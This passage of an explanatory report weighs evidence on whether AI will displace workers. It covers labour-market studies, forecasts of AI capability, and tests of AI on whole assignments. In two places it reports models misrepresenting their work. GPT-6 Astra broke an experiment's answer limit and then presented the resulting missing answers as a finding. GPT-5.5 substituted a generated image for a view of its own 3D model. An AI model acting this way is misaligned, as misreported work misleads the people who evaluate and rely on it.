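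| AI displaces at least 1% to 3% of workers a year | Layoffs rise, or hires fall, by about 140,000 to 400,000 a month, mostly in exposed occupations |
| Displaced workers take a year or more to find a job | Unemployment lasts longer for people from exposed occupations than for others |
| Pay doesn't adjust, or spending falls | Starting pay stays flat while applicants per vacancy rise, or sales fall at businesses that AI hasn't changed |

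For labour's share of income to fall, AI only has to take over tasks faster than new ones appear. Wages also fall only if output grows too slowly to make up for the smaller share. Lasting mass unemployment requires all five conditions at once. If displacement is fast but other work is plentiful, unemployment rises and then falls as people change occupations. If other work is scarce but pay adjusts freely, most people keep working, but for lower pay.

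The most useful evidence would be the share of people from exposed occupations who have a job again a year after losing one, and what that job pays. The share would include people who have stopped looking for work, whom the unemployment rate leaves out. The pay would show whether those who found jobs had to accept much less.

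## How far evidence from today's AI applies to more capable AI

The number of people AI displaces will depend on what future systems can do, but studies of jobs and output measure the effects of the AI people were using when researchers collected the data, and that AI is already out of date.

### How old the evidence is

| Study | Last data | AI in use by then |
|---|---|---|
| Danish workers (Humlum and Vestergaard) | December 2024 | Chatbots |
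| Danish firms (Bonin and colleagues) | Late 2025 | Chatbots, older business AI and early agents |
| Software firms (Chen and Stratton, August version) | March 2026 | Coding assistants and agents |
| US payrolls (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | June 2026 | All of these, but the payroll records don't show who uses them |

To see how much of this evidence covers agents that can finish a day's work, we need to know when such agents appeared. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes successfully half the time. The length is how long a skilled person would need. METR put OpenAI's GPT-5 at a little over two hours in August 2025. That month ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. At that pace, it would take about eight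 months to reach an eight-hour working day:

log₂(8 / 2.3) × 135 days ≈ 243 days

By about April 2026, the best agents could succeed at a day-long software task half the time. Both Danish datasets end before then, as does the August version of Chen and Stratton's software study. The payroll data cover the 43 months after ChatGPT's release, but such agents were available for only about the last three. Few employers could have changed their hiring in response to these agents by June. The November version of Chen and Stratton's study runs to August 2026, which adds a few more months with such agents.

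The researchers acknowledge this limit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no predictions about future effects. Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects on the labour market but think "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us".

Some findings will hold for longer than others. Taobao's agent could handle only about one chat in seventeen, and a better agent would change that figure at once. An estimate of how much more customer support people want when it gets cheaper would still apply after a new model comes out, because that demand depends on the customers.

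### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that even much better AI would change work slowly. Their argument has three main premises.

An AI model can be capable without being widely used at work. A lawyer doesn't spend the day answering bar exam questions, so a model that passes the exam may be of little help in a law firm. Someone has to turn the model into a product that works reliably with the firm's documents and clients, which takes longer than training the model.

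They then argue that AI use spreads only as fast as organisations change. Firms have to retrain people, rewrite procedures and redesign jobs, as factory owners did when they switched to electric motors. A new model can reach millions of users on the day of its release, but that doesn't speed up these changes.

Finally, concerns about safety and liability slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to demand long trials.

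If all three premises hold, a sudden jump in capability would still take decades to reach most jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people's work to shift towards directing and supervising AI.

They have since narrowed the claim. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress. Both sides accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a system that can replace people at almost everything. They also agree that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether anyone is close to building it.

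### Replies to the three premises

The best-known reply is that people have taken up AI unusually fast. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, about four in ten US workers were using generative AI in their jobs. Workers need no new equipment, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

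But fast adoption doesn't refute the second premise, which is about how deeply organisations change. Users in the Bick survey spent about the same share of their hours using AI in August 2026 as in late 2024. Chatbot use can spread quickly because opening one takes a minute, even if handing a department's work to agents may take years.

The gap between capability and use can also close suddenly when AI meets an organisation's standard for a self-contained task. Epoch AI used to test models on making basic charts for its publications. Once a model could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, Epoch began to automate part of its daily chart-making. Epoch is a small research group full of AI enthusiasts, and a wrong chart is easy to spot and fix. An insurer would move more slowly with claims decisions.

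Safety and liability matter much less in marketing or routine programming than in hospitals. Employees also don't always wait for permission. Many of the Danish workers whose workplaces had no chatbot policy used chatbots anyway. Liability is therefore a good reason to expect slow change in medicine or aviation, but a weaker reason to expect it in most office work.

### Why more capable AI might spread faster

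AI that does one task changes the tasks around it, as happened with code review at software firms. AI that could do a whole job would avoid much of that disruption. A remote bookkeeper, for example, might receive invoices by email, enter them in the accounts and ask a manager about anything odd. An AI that could do all of this would use the same inbox and software, and the firm already knows how to supervise a bookkeeper, so it wouldn't need to redesign its accounts department first. New firms could also start with AI in such roles and take customers from firms that were slow to change.

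A manager who trusts a bookkeeper after six months has seen them handle real problems, and can dismiss or sue them for stealing. Firms would need some substitute for that track record and those remedies before they let AI make payments unsupervised.

Anthropic is a useful test because it has reorganised more of its work around agents than almost any other company. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Output also rose among the same employees over time. Yet human attention still limited what the agents could achieve, and employees took on new work building tools to monitor them. Junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring, and hiring managers gave more weight to judgment and autonomy than to technical expertise. Thorough adoption is therefore possible within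 a few years, at least at a company that makes the technology, but with today's agents it also requires changes to people's jobs.

The other reason to expect fast change is that AI could improve AI. Only a handful of AI companies would need to adopt AI thoroughly for this to happen, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent it. Manufacturers that adopted industrial AI needed up to four years to recover from their early losses. If AI research sped up enough, systems that could do whole jobs might arrive while most firms were still reorganising around today's tools.

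### Forecasts of when AI will match experts

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before this update, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

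Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is then:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 times the historical pace

They used several methods to turn this and related data into dates:

| Method | When AI could replace the best AI researchers |
|---|---|
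| Adjust the group's own model to match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Several of the methods use recent data from the same company, so the agreement between their dates is weaker evidence than it looks. METR also wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, it would be contributing a factor of between 1.2 and 2.4. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be contributing a factor as high as 1.7 by November, so either the forecast or the measurement may be wrong. People's reports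 of their own speed have also been unreliable in METR's earlier work.

A forecast of when AI could replace AI researchers is also weak evidence of when it could replace everyone else, because AI could do the best researchers' work in 2027 and still be unable to nurse a patient.

### What the length of tasks can tell us

Forecasters often extend the trend in METR's time horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months after newer models continued the fast trend. If that continued for two years, an eight-hour horizon would grow to more than 300 hours, or about two months of full-time work.

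It is hard to know how long a task AI must be able to complete before it could replace someone. Kokotajlo at first thought that AI would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time before an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. He then cut the requirement to one year because a new model had impressed him. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, this change of judgment alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite length would be enough and had begun to prefer other forecasting methods, as they explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

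The result also varies with the kind of work. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A model with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore do a month of easily checked programming but only about three or four hours of an AI company's ordinary work.

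Outside software, a task's length may barely predict whether AI can do it. MIT researchers studied text-based work from many occupations and found that AI's success rate fell only slightly as task length grew from minutes to weeks. We therefore can't use a trend in the length of programming tasks to predict when AI will be able to do an accountant's or a designer's job.

### Epoch AI's test of its own work

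Epoch AI tested models on whole assignments from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. These included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, analysing AI data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

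Graders found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this still counts as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those assignments if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, whereas a human designer had made a clean, simple chart.

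Epoch published results for newer models on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The index therefore did not reflect a large difference in how well the models did this work.

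Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work wouldn't have solved these problems.

The leading score rose by 17 points in less than a month, if the tasks and grading stayed comparable. It's tempting to conclude that AI is 82% of the way to doing the job, but the average says little about how many assignments it could complete. Suppose an assignment has 20 requirements and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one:

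| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The average score can rise for a long time while almost no assignments are good enough, and then most can become good enough within a few more points. But the last requirements, such as judging which result matters, are probably the hardest, so progress could also stall there.

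The test covers only a few tasks at one unusual organisation, so its result could overstate or understate what AI can do elsewhere. Epoch had already dropped the basic chart task because AI could do it, which made a result of zero passes more likely. The models also had to succeed alone at the first attempt, while employees at most firms can ask a colleague for help or revise a draft after comments.

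### Freelance projects and other whole assignments

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs built it from 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including 3D models, floor plans, animated adverts and web apps. Human judges compare AI's work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge AI's work to be at least as good.

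When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later, so the current rate may be higher.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 a project, three times the budget of the other two. If every attempt cost $150 and 15.8% were acceptable, each acceptable project would cost about $950, and someone would still have to check which projects were acceptable.

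Extending the trend gives very different answers depending on the method. Another sixfold rise over the next eight months would take the success rate to 100% by early 2027. If the odds of success instead rose by the same factor as before, the rate would reach about 58%. Either estimate could be too high, because the earlier rise included a one-off gain from a better set-up.

The projects aren't typical of office work. Epoch AI notes that the index includes only work that judges can assess by looking at it, so it leans towards multimedia. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and need no knowledge of a particular employer. AI may do better on text and spreadsheets than these rates imply, and worse on work that depends on knowing the employer.

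The index also supports the doubt about task length. Models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and code that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly.

AI graders can badly exaggerate AI progress. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that was accurate for older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human graders passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A client would discover this only by opening the model.

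Whether AI can work alone depends on the quality required as much as on the task. Fortune (2026) reports that in the MIT study, AI often met a minimum standard but struggled to produce good work without a person to refine it. A business that needs a passable product description may already be able to use AI alone, but one that sells careful research can't. AI could therefore start displacing workers where customers accept passable work, before it meets a standard like Epoch's.

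*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could discover a new training technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and AI can make researchers faster long before it can replace them. But the result is a reason to doubt that the remaining steps towards AI taking over AI research will be quick.

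### Capability and adoption need different evidence

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are mainly about capability. Tests of AI on whole assignments and measurements of research speed at AI companies help to check them, while surveys of how many firms use AI are almost no help. Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with their critics is mostly about adoption, so another high test score wouldn't settle it. The best evidence would be how long employers take to hand over tasks that AI already does to their standard.

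Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But he says this definition of capability leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

Employment figures reflect capability and adoption together. If jobs in exposed occupations hold steady, AI may be too weak to replace people, or firms may be slow to use it. A reader can keep the two apart by giving each its own probability:

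chance of transformation = chance AI becomes capable enough × chance firms then adopt it fast enough

Two hypothetical readers both put the chance that AI transforms work in the early 2030s at 12%. The first thinks AI has a 60% chance of becoming capable enough and, if it does, only a 20% chance of being adopted quickly. The second puts those chances at 15% and 80%. If AI then starts to meet employers' standards across most office work, the first reader should raise the estimate of transformation to 20%, and the second to 80%.
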